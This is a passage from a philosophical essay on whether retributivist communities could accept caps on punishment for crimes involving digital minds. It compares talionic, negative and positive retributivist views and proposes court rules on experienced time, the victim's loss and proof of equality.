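| Talionic | 2 | Punishment must resemble the crime, and resemblance has no amount | A thousand years of pain does not resemble a quick killing |
| Negative retributivist | 4 | Severity is the liberty the state takes away, however the prisoner experiences it | A technician can read the speed of a sentence from the machine, so it is an objective feature too |
| Positive retributivist | 3 | Too much and too little are both errors, and a court should minimise the total | The same reasoning would let a court convict an innocent man to avoid missing two guilty ones |
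| Believes some offences are infinitely grave | 5 | The wrong was not finite | God has reserved the rest of the punishment for himself |

A talionic community can understand its principle in two ways. If it wants the offender to lose as much as his victim lost, it accepts the second premise and supplies the figure, which makes it the easiest of the four to persuade. If it follows Waldron, it wants the punishment to share the features that made the crime wrong. Kramer explains in a review for Jotwell that basic moral values determine how abstractly to describe those features, so a community with unusual values has a good deal of freedom in describing them. A community that prizes obedience above everything else could describe every crime as defiance, which would not indicate how long the offender should suffer.

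The negative retributivist has the least reason to resist a cap, since she has no duty to punish up to the limit. If she shares Gray's view that suffering is a side effect of punishment, she is most likely to disagree with the fourth premise.

A positive retributivist who rejects the third premise treats desert as a target for the whole penal system. On her view, a policy that punishes one man for a century longer than he deserves may be justified if it prevents larger shortfalls in the punishment of others. Moore could not accept this, because he allows punishment only because it is deserved. Someone who cares about the total amount of justice in the world could accept it, and she might also accept that innocent people will sometimes go to prison. The reply in the table would then fail, but she would have given up the prohibition on punishing the innocent, which most people consider central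 to retributivism.

### Rules a court could apply

A community that accepted the argument would still need rules for its judges. One rule would state every maximum sentence in years as the prisoner experiences them, and add together the years served by all his copies and restored versions. Otherwise an operator could divide a thousand-year sentence among a hundred copies and claim that nobody had served more than ten years.

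Another rule would forbid any punishment more severe than the victim's loss. Suppose a man held a digital mind captive for three experienced years, and the court wants to confine him for one calendar year at a thousand times human speed. Under the first rule this is a thousand-year sentence. The second rule allows at most three experienced years, so he must go free after about 26 hours of calendar time.

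The second rule would prevent the court from punishing a would-be murderer whose gun jammed, because nobody lost anything. The code could avoid this by referring to the loss an offender intended or knowingly risked. Some communities would also object that their law already takes more than the victim lost. Exodus requires a thief who has slaughtered or sold a stolen ox to repay five oxen. A community that extended this ratio to captivity could impose fifteen years instead of three. Fifteen years would still be a cap, and the outsider could point out that the same book prescribes only one eye for an eye.

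A third rule would make the punisher prove equality. It follows the qisas condition that a court must not retaliate unless it can ensure that the retaliation is no worse than the injury. Suppose a man tormented someone for a month, and the court wants to sentence him to ordinary imprisonment instead of the same torment. Its experts think the equivalent term is between 20 and 45 years. Under this rule the court may impose only 20, because it cannot show that a longer term would not be excessive.

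Positive retributivists will object, probably correctly, that the rule gives many tormentors less than they deserve. But if punishing a guilty person too much wrongs him in the same way as punishing an innocent person, retributivists need a reason to demand proof that he is guilty but not proof that he deserves his sentence.

The rule would exclude most new forms of suffering, since nobody could show how a century of edited experience compares with a human injury. It also requires someone outside the prison to check the proof. If only the operator could read the machine's records, he could report any speed he liked, so the code would have to give inspectors direct access to them.

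### Trivial crimes and deserved atrocities

A community can satisfy every premise and still punish people monstrously, because it decides which acts are wrong and how wrong they are. Suppose it declares that mocking its founder is as grave as murder. The mocker then gets the same forty years as a murderer, which is a finite penalty for a finite crime. Lippke holds that desert also restricts what a state may make a crime, but this doesn't protect the mocker, because members think the mockery was wicked.

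The rule about the victim's loss does more, since it requires the court to identify someone who lost something. The community might answer that the joke hurt everyone. If 100,000 members were each upset for an hour, their losses would add up to more than eleven years. A code could prevent this by counting only the gravest loss to any one person, which would reduce the mocker's maximum to an hour. But that code would also limit the man who tormented 10,000 minds to two years, which few retributivists would accept. They would need to explain why large losses add up and small ones don't.

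The court could also multiply the offences. If every day of unbelief is a separate crime that deserves one week in prison, ten years of unbelief deserve seventy years. Taha's execution shows that dissenters are most at risk from such definitions. Arguing for a cap may itself be a capital crime, and the cap would not protect the dissenter who argued for it.

The other gap concerns crimes that really are enormous. Suppose a man ran a digital mind at high speed and tormented it for two thousand experienced years. If a machine had recorded everything the victim felt, the court could make the man live through the recording. This punishment would satisfy all three rules, because the court would have counted experienced time, kept within the victim's loss and proved that the punishment exactly equaled the crime. The argument for a cap would not rule it out either.

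Reiman opposed even deserved executions, partly because a condemned prisoner foresees his death and knows that other people will cause it. A man at the start of a two-thousand-year recording would foresee far more suffering, and would know that people had chosen it for him. But Reiman also appeals to civilisation, a value separate from desert that the community may not share.

An outsider would have to look for a different premise in the community's beliefs. Jews and Christians have the biblical limit of forty lashes, and Kantians have the ban on maltreating a condemned murderer. Retributivists who see punishment as a message have a reason to keep the offender capable of understanding it. A community that believes only that wrongdoers should suffer as much as their victims did has none of these premises, and an outsider could not honestly tell its members that their principles forbid the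 recording. She could still say she thinks it would be wrong. Rawls called this declaration, which means stating one's own doctrine without expecting others to share it.
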